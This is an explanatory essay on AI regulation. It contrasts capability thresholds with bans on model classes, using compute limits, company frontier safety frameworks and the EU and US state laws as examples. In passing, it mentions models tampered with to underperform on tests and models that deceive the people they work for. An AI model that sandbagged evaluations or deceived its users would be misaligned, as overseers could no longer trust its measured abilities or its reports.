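# Capability Thresholds and Bans on Model Classes in AI Regulation

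## How rules can exclude a technology

Laws can use capability thresholds and class prohibitions to exclude artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A capability threshold is a rule, which may be a ban, that takes effect when a system's measured ability at a task reaches a stated level. A class prohibition bans every system of a defined kind, without requiring authorities to show that a particular system is dangerous.

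Capability thresholds and bans on model classes both have precedents in product safety. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites the US limit on lead in the accessible parts of children's products, 100 parts per million, as an example of a threshold on a property of the product itself. A toy passes or fails based on a laboratory measurement. The Toxic Substances Control Act instead restricts a class of substances. It bars anyone from manufacturing a "new chemical substance" without a licence, even if the substance is harmless. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that a substance counts as new if it is missing from a list that the Environmental Protection Agency keeps.

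### Frontier models and the points where law can act

The dispute over AI mostly concerns general-purpose systems, which can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing text, producing code and operating a computer. Developers build them by deep learning, in which a training program adjusts a large network's weights, the strengths of its connections, until its outputs fit a huge body of examples. Developers do not program the resulting abilities by hand and often cannot predict them. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so the set of frontier models keeps changing.

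Drafters also have to distinguish a model from a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A system may include a filter that blocks an ability the underlying model still has. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, defined the models it covered without regard to such filters.

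Governments can regulate a frontier model at four stages. Before training, the developer gathers data and secures computer chips, and a government can restrict either or require a licence, but there is no model yet to test. Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good outputs. A rule could cap the size of the training run or require checks partway through. Before release, testers can examine the finished model. Once the model is in use, authorities can collect incident reports, count users and order changes, unless the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, in which case nobody can recall them.

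The boundaries between these points have become less clear. Companies use models internally, where outsiders see little of them, so a model can be in use before it is released. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have also come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is run (inference).

A regulator can also know different things at different stages. Bommasani and colleagues call the point at which a quantity can be known its "determination time". A developer can estimate the computation a model will need before training starts, because it has to budget for it. Test results come only after development, and the effect on the public only after deployment. This timing limits which duties make sense, because a developer who learns after deployment that a law covers its model can hardly go back and take more care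 over the training data. A regulator who wants to act early must therefore rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the rule is really about.

### Means and ends, micro and macro

A 2018 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine on safety regulation in high-hazard industries, such as pipelines and offshore drilling, offers useful terms for sorting rules. Its second chapter, *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, distinguishes means-based rules from ends-based rules. A means-based rule requires a firm to take or avoid an action, while an ends-based rule requires it to achieve or avoid a result and lets it choose the method.

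The other distinction is whether a rule addresses one contributor to a problem (micro-level) or the problem as a whole (macro-level). US car regulation has both. Hundreds of federal standards each address one factor in crashes, such as lighting, braking or stability. The fuel economy rules are macro-level because they set an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet without limiting engine size or weight.

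Crossing the two distinctions gives four types of rule. The everyday examples below come from the National Academies.

| Type | Everyday rule | AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | Put up a hazard sign in a set colour scheme | Do not train a model with more than a set amount of computation |
| Micro-ends | An electrical component must pass a test for shock resistance | Do not release a model that scores above a set level at finding software vulnerabilities |
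| Macro-means | Establish and carry out a safety management programme | Write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk |
| Macro-ends | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards | Take due care that automated decisions do not harm people |

So far, limits on computation exist only in proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, compares eight such proposals. Four would ban training outright above a set limit, but their limits differ by up to a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

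The vulnerability rule is hypothetical in the form given here. Bommasani and colleagues mention this sort of benchmark performance as a way to identify models that might enable cyberattacks, which is a weaker measure than forbidding their release. The closest examples in use are voluntary. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies whose safety frameworks tie deployment to risk thresholds. It finds that the companies differ substantially in how they apply and test these thresholds. The National Academies use the word "regulation" only for binding commands, so these frameworks don't count as regulation under that definition.

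California has enacted the planning rule in SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it every year. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Colorado is an example of the general duty. By June 2025 it had enacted a duty of care for developers and deployers of AI systems that make decisions about people.

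Macro-level rules rarely exclude a technology by themselves. A company required to write a risk plan can do so, follow it, and conclude that its model is fit to release. A general duty takes effect mainly through liability after harm has occurred, and the National Academies doubt that liability can be the only control where the harm could be catastrophic. The rules that exclude a technology in advance are mostly in the micro row of the table, and they forbid either a particular way of building it or a particular measured result.

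The usual trade-off is between ease of checking and closeness to the harm. An inspector can easily verify a prescribed action, but the action may be only loosely connected with safety, and the firm cannot switch to something better. A prescribed result is closer to what the public cares about and leaves room for invention, provided that somebody can measure it reliably and at tolerable cost. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (Coglianese 2019), a talk by a member of the committee that wrote the 2018 report, warns against treating such lists of pros and cons as settled. It points out that if a firm can reach a required result in only one way, prescribing the result leaves it no more freedom than prescribing the action. So if AI developers knew no way to keep a model under a capability limit except to train a smaller model, the limit would in practice be a cap on size.

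### How testers measure capability

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks or questions used to score models. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real settings. Sometimes the questions were in the model's training data, and often the test covers only a small part of the real work.

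Dangerous-capability evaluations test for more specific abilities, such as helping someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Developers tend to run them in stages. One company framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for preliminary tests, then an in-depth study if those tests cannot rule out hazardous proficiency. The results can be concrete. For example, an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

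Neither kind of test shows how much the model helps a person. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, usually end once the harmful text appears, without establishing whether anyone could act on it or whether a web search would have served as well. A human-uplift trial tries to measure the model's effect by randomly assigning volunteers to attempt a task with either the model or ordinary tools, then comparing the groups. If 30% succeed with the model and 20% with web search alone, the model's uplift is ten percentage points. Reporting only the 30% would make the uplift look three times as large. Research on weapons-related uplift has moved from qualitative demonstrations towards randomised trials.

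The fourth measure, the task time horizon, is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates it using tasks for which it knows how long a skilled human needs. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need far less than an hour, or more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the horizon's doubling time for software tasks at about seven months. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1", from January 2026, gave 89 days for the period since 2024. By May 2026, "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's current tasks, so a law could not at present set a dependable threshold much higher than that.

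Unlike the amount of lead in a toy, a model's score on any of these measures depends on how hard the tester works to bring out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. Testers may reword the instructions, give the model tools, let it reason for longer, or train it further on the task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target for elicitation as the abilities a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort. It cites an experiment in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times without changing the model.

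That is a large margin for a legal threshold. A test with weak elicitation can clear a model that a determined user will later get to exceed the threshold, and someone may discover a new technique after release. Strong elicitation also helps catch a model that somebody has adjusted to underperform on tests. But there is always another way to improve a score, and the same paper leaves open how much effort is enough. A rule that sets a threshold score is incomplete unless it also specifies the elicitation effort behind it.

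### Training compute as a proxy

Lawmakers have mostly avoided this difficulty by basing thresholds on training compute, which is easier to count. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

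The similar abbreviation FLOPS, or FLOP/s, means operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses FLOP for the amount of calculation in a training run and FLOPS for the speed of the hardware. Executive Order 14110 used both measures, requiring reports on very large training runs and on computer clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running continuously at exactly that speed would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real runs take longer because they don't use all of the hardware's capacity.

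A training compute threshold appeals to legislators because capability tends to rise with compute, and the developer can calculate the amount before the run begins, using fairly well-accepted methods. A company that operates the data centre may also be able to check the figure. A threshold based on test results offers none of this certainty in advance. A compute threshold also keeps the number of regulated models small. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, a legal commentary on the law that Illinois adopted in July 2026, counted only a handful of models above 10²⁶ operations and reported projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

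Compute is nonetheless a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for the risk that the law is meant to address. The Institute for Law & AI's paper *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that nested proxies easily drift from their purpose, and cites US export controls as a precedent. In the 1990s, these controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines kept exceeding the threshold, and the Clinton administration kept revising it. Eventually the metric itself became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective at best for several years.

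Frontier training runs have doubled in size about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a fixed compute threshold covers more AI models each year. Meanwhile, better methods let developers get more capability from less training, and some of the most capable models may come to fall below the threshold. One such method is distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one and takes little compute. Thresholds also leave out inference, the computation done when a model is used. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing compute-threshold regimes and found none that attached a duty to inference. Regulators also have trouble checking training compute because they still rely on the figures that developers report.

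Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute may work best as an inexpensive first filter for finding the models that regulators should examine more closely. Such a filter does not settle whether the law should exclude an AI system for what it measurably does or for the kind of system it is.

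## Telling a capability threshold from a ban on a class of models

A rule that applies only to some AI systems must specify which systems it covers and what the consequences are. A legislature can define the covered systems by a measured property, such as a test score, or by kind, such as every model from a certain maker. It can then impose duties, such as testing and reporting, or exclude the systems by making them unlawful to build, release or use. Either definition can be combined with either consequence, which gives four types of rule.

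| | Crossing the line brings duties | Crossing the line brings exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Line drawn at a measured ability | Trigger: developers of general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", judged partly by benchmarks, have extra duties under the EU's AI Act | Ceiling: nobody may release a model that scores above a set level at finding software vulnerabilities (hypothetical) |
| Line drawn around a kind | Duties on a class: providers of "high-risk" systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, must meet EU requirements | Class prohibition: US civilian agencies must remove every product of the Chinese developer DeepSeek |

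The term "capability threshold" describes only how the law draws the line, so a threshold can be either a trigger or a ceiling. "Class prohibition" describes both the line and the consequence. The two terms are therefore not opposites, and someone who argues for "thresholds instead of bans" may be comparing a trigger with a class prohibition. Because those two differ in both the line and the consequence, the comparison can't show whether the advantage comes from measuring capability or from the milder consequence. It is fairer to compare a class prohibition with a ceiling, because both are bans and differ only in how the line is drawn.

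The 2024 debate over California's SB 1047 mixed objections to the bill's threshold with objections to the duties it imposed. The bill would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. It would not have banned a model simply for crossing the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) criticize the threshold in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, pointing out that no research had shown models above it to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Opponents who said the bill would stifle innovation were objecting to the duties.

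The legislature responded partly by changing which models the bill covered. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that an early version also covered any model expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations. The final version dropped that clause and added a condition that training cost more than $100 million. This would have exempted cheaper models in future, but it did not settle whether the duties were worth the burden. The governor vetoed the bill.

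General advice on regulatory design can blur the same distinction. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, by Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, favors performance standards, which limit results, over rules that require particular equipment, because firms can then choose how to comply. But that freedom also depends on how strict the limit is.

### A car standard that names no engine

EU law requires carmakers to cut the carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions of new cars by 100% by 2035, compared with 2021. The target applies to the fleet average and doesn't specify a type of engine. But no car has negative exhaust emissions, so the average can reach 0 grams per kilometre only if every car emits no CO₂, which petrol and diesel cars can't do. The rule therefore effectively ends sales of new petrol and diesel cars, as Yeni Safak's *EU Parliament panel backs lower 2035 car emissions target*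 notes. Journalists routinely call it a combustion-engine ban.

Whether the rule is a threshold or a ban depends on what an inspector has to prove. Under the current rule, the inspector has to prove only how much CO₂ a car emits and does not need to check what kind of engine it has. An engine that burned hydrogen, which contains no carbon, could in principle pass. So the standard is formally a ceiling on emissions, although for the cars people actually buy it has nearly the effect of a ban on a class of engines. The form still matters, because an engineer who solves the emissions problem can bring the excluded technology back without a change in the law.

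The EU may now loosen the rule. The European Commission proposed a 90% target in December 2025, and on 4 November 2026 the European Parliament's Environment Committee voted 48 to 30 for 87.5%. Credits for using low-carbon steel made in the EU would cover another 7.5 percentage points, for a total of 95%. The committee's vote is only a negotiating position. According to Motor1's *EU Softens 2035 Combustion Engine Ban, Giving Carmakers More Breathing Room* (2026), the 100% target stands until the full Parliament has voted, which is expected in December, and any deal with EU governments has become law.

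A change of 12.5 points makes a large difference to what carmakers can sell. If every combustion car emitted as much as the average new car of 2021, combustion cars could make up one in eight sales, with electric cars making up the rest. The share could be higher for cleaner designs. Primary Ignition's *MEPs on Environment Committee vote 48 to 30* (2026) reports a projection by the campaign group Transport & Environment that carmakers could comply even if half their sales were range-extender cars, which are electric cars with an on-board engine to recharge the battery. Massimiliano Salini, the member steering the text through Parliament, said it would protect "technological freedom". The old and new targets are both performance standards, so any freedom carmakers gain comes from the change in the number, not from a different type of rule.

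The committee's text would also count a car as "zero-emission" if it ran exclusively on eligible renewable or low-carbon fuels, even though its exhaust contained CO₂. The car would qualify because of its type rather than its measured emissions. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* reports that a small electric car made in the EU would count as 1.4 cars in a manufacturer's average, so the place of manufacture would affect the result too. A rule that looks like a measurement can therefore still favour certain classes of car.

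A ceiling on AI could work like the 0-gram target. Suppose a law prohibited models from giving any help with breaking into computers. Programmers need much of the same knowledge to secure computers, so perhaps no general-purpose model that writes good code could comply. The law would then exclude general-purpose models without naming them.

### Crops, and whether to regulate the product or the technique

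A long-running question about genetically modified crops is whether the law should regulate them based on the finished plant or on how it was bred. Canada focuses mainly on the plant. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA) bases its oversight on a product's characteristics, "regardless of how it was developed". Its rules apply to a "plant with novel traits", which Inf'OGM, a French information service on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), explains as a plant with a trait that the breeder introduced intentionally and that is new to cultivated populations of the species. A plant that meets this definition must be assessed before release.

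The agency's reason for this choice, given in guidance quoted by the American Seed Trade Association's *Canadian Food Inspection Agency Finalizes Guidance on Plants with Novel Traits*, is that gene editing raises no safety concerns that other ways of developing plants don't also raise. But the technique still plays a small part in Canadian policy. In its summary of the guidance, Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada's *Chair’s Report to the Minister on the Industry-Government Technical Committee* treats an edited crop as not novel if it contains no DNA from another species and has no capacity to harm the environment. Foreign DNA is a property of the plant that an inspector can look for, but it is also evidence of how the plant was developed.

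The EU's 2001 GMO law defines what it covers by the technique used to make an organism. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law covers plants made with newer methods of targeted editing, however small the change. The law requires authorisation before plants in this class can be sold. People who say that the EU "bans" GMOs are therefore confusing what the law covers with what it requires, although a hard enough authorisation process can keep a product off the market for years.

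A new regulation will move the EU part of the way towards Canada's approach. The EU adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026, and it will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. It divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 is for plants whose changes are few and simple enough that conventional breeding could have produced them; the Commission's 2023 proposal set the limit at 20 genetic modifications per plant. Once officials verify a plant's status, the law treats it much like a conventional one. More heavily altered plants go into category 2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticidal substances also go into category 2, however few their changes, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026).

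The technique used to make a plant determines whether the regulation covers it. Within that scope, the regulation shifts the focus from how breeders make a plant to what the plant is, as news reports said, including WAM's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* (2026) in almost those words. The regulation covers targeted mutagenesis, which edits a plant's existing genes, and cisgenesis, which adds genes from plants that breeders could cross with it. It does not cover the insertion of genes from species that cannot be crossed, according to the text published by the Council of the EU. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category. This rule bans a class of plants within a law that otherwise imposes duties, and it applies to a category 1 plant even though a conventional breeder could have produced the same changes.

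If a technique creates no dangers that an examination of the finished product would miss, regulating the technique burdens harmless products and gains nothing. The Canadian agency takes this view of gene editing, which is reasonable if testers can examine a plant well. The argument applies to AI only to the extent that tests of a finished model are reliable, and a model's measured ability can depend heavily on how hard the testers try to bring it out.

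### A limit on computation

Several proposed treaties would cap the computation used to train a model. Such a cap is a precise numerical threshold, but it applies to how a model is trained rather than what it can do. A training run that exceeded the cap would be illegal even if the resulting model were useless, while a run below it would be legal however capable the model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example of the second case. In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Such models also improve with more compute at inference, which a limit on training compute doesn't count.

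A compute cap is therefore best understood as a ban on a class of models, those trained with more than a set amount of computation. Officials don't have to show that a particular model in the class can do anything dangerous. A law can also use a compute limit to impose reporting duties on a class instead of banning it, as California's SB 53 does. Lawyers and journalists tend to call both kinds of limit thresholds, which is accurate, but neither is a capability threshold.

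The amount of computation used to train a model is easier to establish than the model's abilities, but it can still be hard to decide what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation spent on generating artificial training data, or on a stretch of training that failed and had to restart from an earlier saved copy. They also ask about models that keep learning after release, since the developer might have to count all of their use as training. Legislators could answer each of these questions, but if two US states answered differently, a model could be covered by the law in one state and not the other, even if both statutes set the same threshold.

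### Excluding a model because of its maker

A class of models can also be defined by who made them. On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order that bars civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they have, along with third-party tools built using DeepSeek's models. The department has no authority over the military or the intelligence services (Khaleej Times, *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies*, 2026). Agencies had 60 days to ask for exceptions, and governments including those of Belgium, Italy and Taiwan had already barred officials from using DeepSeek, according to Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies*.

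No test score could remove a DeepSeek model from this class. The legal basis is a 2018 act on supply-chain security. Under its rules, according to the National Law Review, a federal council assesses a product's supplier and can recommend an order excluding that supplier from government purchasing. The order names a company and its affiliates, not a country, but much of the reasoning is about the country, because DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the authorities wide access to companies' systems.

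The department's worry that DeepSeek tracks its users applies to only part of the excluded class, the models that the company hosts itself. DeepSeek also publishes model weights, and an agency could run a downloaded copy on its own machines without sending prompts to China, but the order excludes that copy too. The department's warning that the models themselves may contain malware does apply to downloaded copies. The department would have to inspect each model to find out whether it contains malware, and prohibiting the whole class makes that inspection unnecessary.

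The order also shows that an "exclusion" must specify what the models are excluded from. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, notes that DeepSeek's products remain lawful on private computers, so the order keeps a class of models out of one group of buyers. A law could instead forbid releasing a class of models to the public, or training it, but either would be a far larger step and need stronger reasons.

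### When ability defines the class

Bills that would ban superintelligence differ in wording, but they define it at least partly by what a system can do, typically exceed human ability across most domains. So although such a ban looks like another ban on a class of models, proving that a system belongs to the class requires measuring its ability, and in many more domains than a threshold for a single skill would require.

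A statute can appear to name a kind of thing when its scope actually depends on a measurement. A US federal energy statute, for example, covers the "small electric motor". In 2010 the Department of Energy defined this to include motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A trade association sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small, and lost in 2011. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* uses the case to show how courts treat an agency's definition. Superintelligence, unlike motor power, has no agreed unit or test.

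So a ban on a class of models defined by ability is in effect a capability ceiling, and it has the same measurement problem. Testers generally can't measure what a model can do until it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training, when the most worrying ones are likely to appear, and that for part of that time there may be no fact about them to establish. A ban meant to prevent a system from being built could then catch its developer only after the system exists.

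A system far beyond human ability would probably be recognizable as superintelligent without fine measurement. But officials would want to stop development well before that point, so they would have to act on systems that were strong in some domains and weak in others. Experts would disagree about whether those systems met the definition.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if a law applies only once a developer discovers a dangerous property, the developer has a reason not to look for one. This matters because the public currently relies on developers for much of what it knows about these systems. Their warning is about rules that impose duties on developers, but the incentive should be stronger under a ban, because a developer who found a dangerous property would lose the whole model.

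A class defined by architecture, training method or purpose avoids most of this. An inspector could check design documents and training records without measuring how capable the model was, and could start before training began. There would still be disputes about which models belonged to the class, much as the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether newer gene-editing methods counted as genetic modification. But a court can settle these disputes by interpreting the law, without guessing at a model's hidden abilities.

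These classes may miss the danger. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The threshold for other models was a thousand times higher. Anyone who can see the training data can tell which threshold applies. But a general-purpose model that had learned dangerous biology from textbooks and papers would face only the higher one, because its training data was not mainly biological sequences.

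The danger may also come from a combination of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models. One is a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous, non-public knowledge of biology, while the other has that knowledge but is otherwise weak. Each might satisfy any sensible rule about models, yet together they could do serious harm. A ceiling applied to each model separately would also fail here, unless the testers tested the two together.

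### Rules about uses and rules about companies

A ban on a use forbids something people do with a system but leaves the system itself lawful. A company might be free to use a chatbot for customer service but forbidden to use the same one to decide who gets a loan. A ban on a class of systems built for a certain purpose is similar, but it binds the developer and can apply before anyone uses the system. Such a ban does little to restrict general-purpose models, because their developers do not build them for a particular purpose.

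Rules about uses are poorly suited to dangers that arise in training. If a model tends to deceive the people it works for, its users can't easily detect this and may be the first people harmed. Such rules can also apply more broadly than expected. HB 1709, a bill Texas considered in 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments whenever an AI system materially affected a person's access to jobs or services. As Ball and Ramakrishnan read it, a small firm that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

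Their own proposal is entity-based regulation, which regulates the company rather than a model or a use. In their sample text, the law applies to a developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The developer's duties would cover everything risky it does. They compare this with banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. By contrast, approving medicines one product at a time works because a medicine already on sale rarely becomes more dangerous through something the manufacturer does later.

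The argument is strongest where the risk has little to do with any model's properties. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. A rule about models would not cover either failure. An entity-based law also doesn't have to define a "new" model, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine existing ones. It could require the company to report regularly on any major new capabilities it finds in its systems.

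SB 53 already combines a compute threshold for models with a revenue threshold for companies. The DeepSeek order also targets a company, but it excludes the company's products, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate its conduct. Their proposal doesn't specify which models, if any, a company may not build, so a legislature that wanted to exclude some would still have to add a ceiling or a ban on a class of models to the company's duties.

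Spending is also a proxy, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need less frequent revision than a model-based threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their products. That seems plausible, but DeepSeek surprised the industry in January 2025 with a cheap and highly capable chatbot, which suggests that spending doesn't always indicate ability. They accept that dangerous abilities may eventually spread to developers well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for how to regulate those developers.

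## How capability thresholds work in current AI rules

Most capability thresholds for AI appear in policies that companies write for themselves. Nearly all of them are triggers, meaning that a company names an ability it considers dangerous, tests new models for it, and adds safeguards once a model has it. Laws in Europe and the United States mostly apply to models based on how much computation was used to train them, and leave developers to work out which abilities are dangerous.

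### From a feared harm to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out each step, and OpenAI has since had to apply it to a model at the highest level. The process starts with a threat model, which describes who could cause a severe harm and how. A harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a danger only if the danger is also plausible, measurable, beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research currently meet these conditions.

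In one threat model, terrorists want to make a known pathogen but lack the training. The next step is to ask which capability would remove that obstacle. OpenAI hypothesizes that laboratory skill is one of the main bottlenecks, especially tacit knowledge, which experts have but seldom write down. Its testers therefore check whether a model can help with laboratory work.

The company then has to decide how much of the ability matters. OpenAI uses two levels, "High" for capabilities that make an existing danger worse and "Critical" for those that create a danger with no ready precedent. A model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making one without human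 intervention.

Nobody can ethically test whether a model would help a real terrorist, so testers use question sets as proxies. OpenAI picks an "indicative threshold" for each one in advance, a score at which the model may have reached a given capability level. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four such tests for the High level in biology, run on the model OpenAI released in September 2026.

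| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

For three of the tests, OpenAI set the threshold at the score of a human expert at about the 80th percentile, and for the tacit-knowledge test it used the experts' consensus answers.

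The last column adds a safety margin. Astra refused many of the questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly, so OpenAI counted every refusal as a success. This put Astra above the threshold on the tacit-knowledge test, raising the number of thresholds it exceeded from two to three. As a precaution, OpenAI then treated the model as High, but accepted that laboratory trials might later change that conclusion. It also regards any test result as a lower bound on a model's capability.

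In the final step, the model's capability level determines which protections it needs. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release, along with security controls against theft. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Test scores alone don't settle the decision, since the group can also consider the quality of the tests and anything else it knows about the model.

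### How much risk is acceptable

A capability threshold doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes it from a risk threshold, which limits the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

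Risk thresholds can help set capability thresholds. A regulator or company first decides how much risk it will accept. Analysts then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the safeguards attached to it should bring the risk back below the limit.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a government will accept at most one additional biological attack per century because of a model, and that 20 groups attempt an attack each year. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points (0.01 additional attacks a year divided by 20 attempts). If safeguards kept 99 out of 100 groups from getting the model's help, the permitted increase for a group that did get help would be five percentage points. The acceptable level of capability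 therefore depends on how good the safeguards are, so a threshold that omits them is incomplete.

The calculation also shows why companies don't rely on risk thresholds directly. Nobody has a reliable figure for the number of groups, and a trial with a few hundred volunteers couldn't detect an increase of 0.05 percentage points. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies base decisions mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk thresholds to inform where they set them. They think an explicit limit on risk would make it harder for a company to decide what risk is acceptable after seeing its own results. But the limit also gives the company a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to set the limit, because this requires weighing harms against benefits for everyone.

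Two years later, the estimates were still weak. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the best methods. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and assign each a probability, but nobody can write a comparable list for a general-purpose model because it operates in open-ended settings.

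Companies have mostly set capability thresholds without first setting a risk limit. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm but doesn't say what probability of it would be acceptable. Outsiders can argue that its High threshold is too strict or too lax, but they can't check it against any stated goal.

### What the laws measure

Among current laws, Article 51 of the EU AI Act comes closest to setting a capability threshold. It classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. This threshold rises as the best models improve. It doesn't refer to any particular danger, so a model could cross it without being able to help anyone make a weapon.

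In practice, the Act's compute threshold is the main test for whether a model poses systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds it must notify the European Commission, but can argue that the model exceptionally poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk. Developers of models above the threshold must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain security.

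California's SB 53 requires large developers to have a risk framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Each developer therefore writes its own capability thresholds, but the law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's own definition of severe harm starts much higher, at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, although OpenAI notes that its wider safety measures also cover smaller harms. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the California and EU rules.

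New York's RAISE Act, like the Illinois law, sets its threshold by computation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (April 2026).

| Rule | What puts a model over the line | Who measures | Trigger or ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The developer, though the Commission can designate a model itself | Trigger |
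| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties also require revenue above $500 million | The developer | Trigger |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | The developer | Trigger |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | The developer | Trigger |
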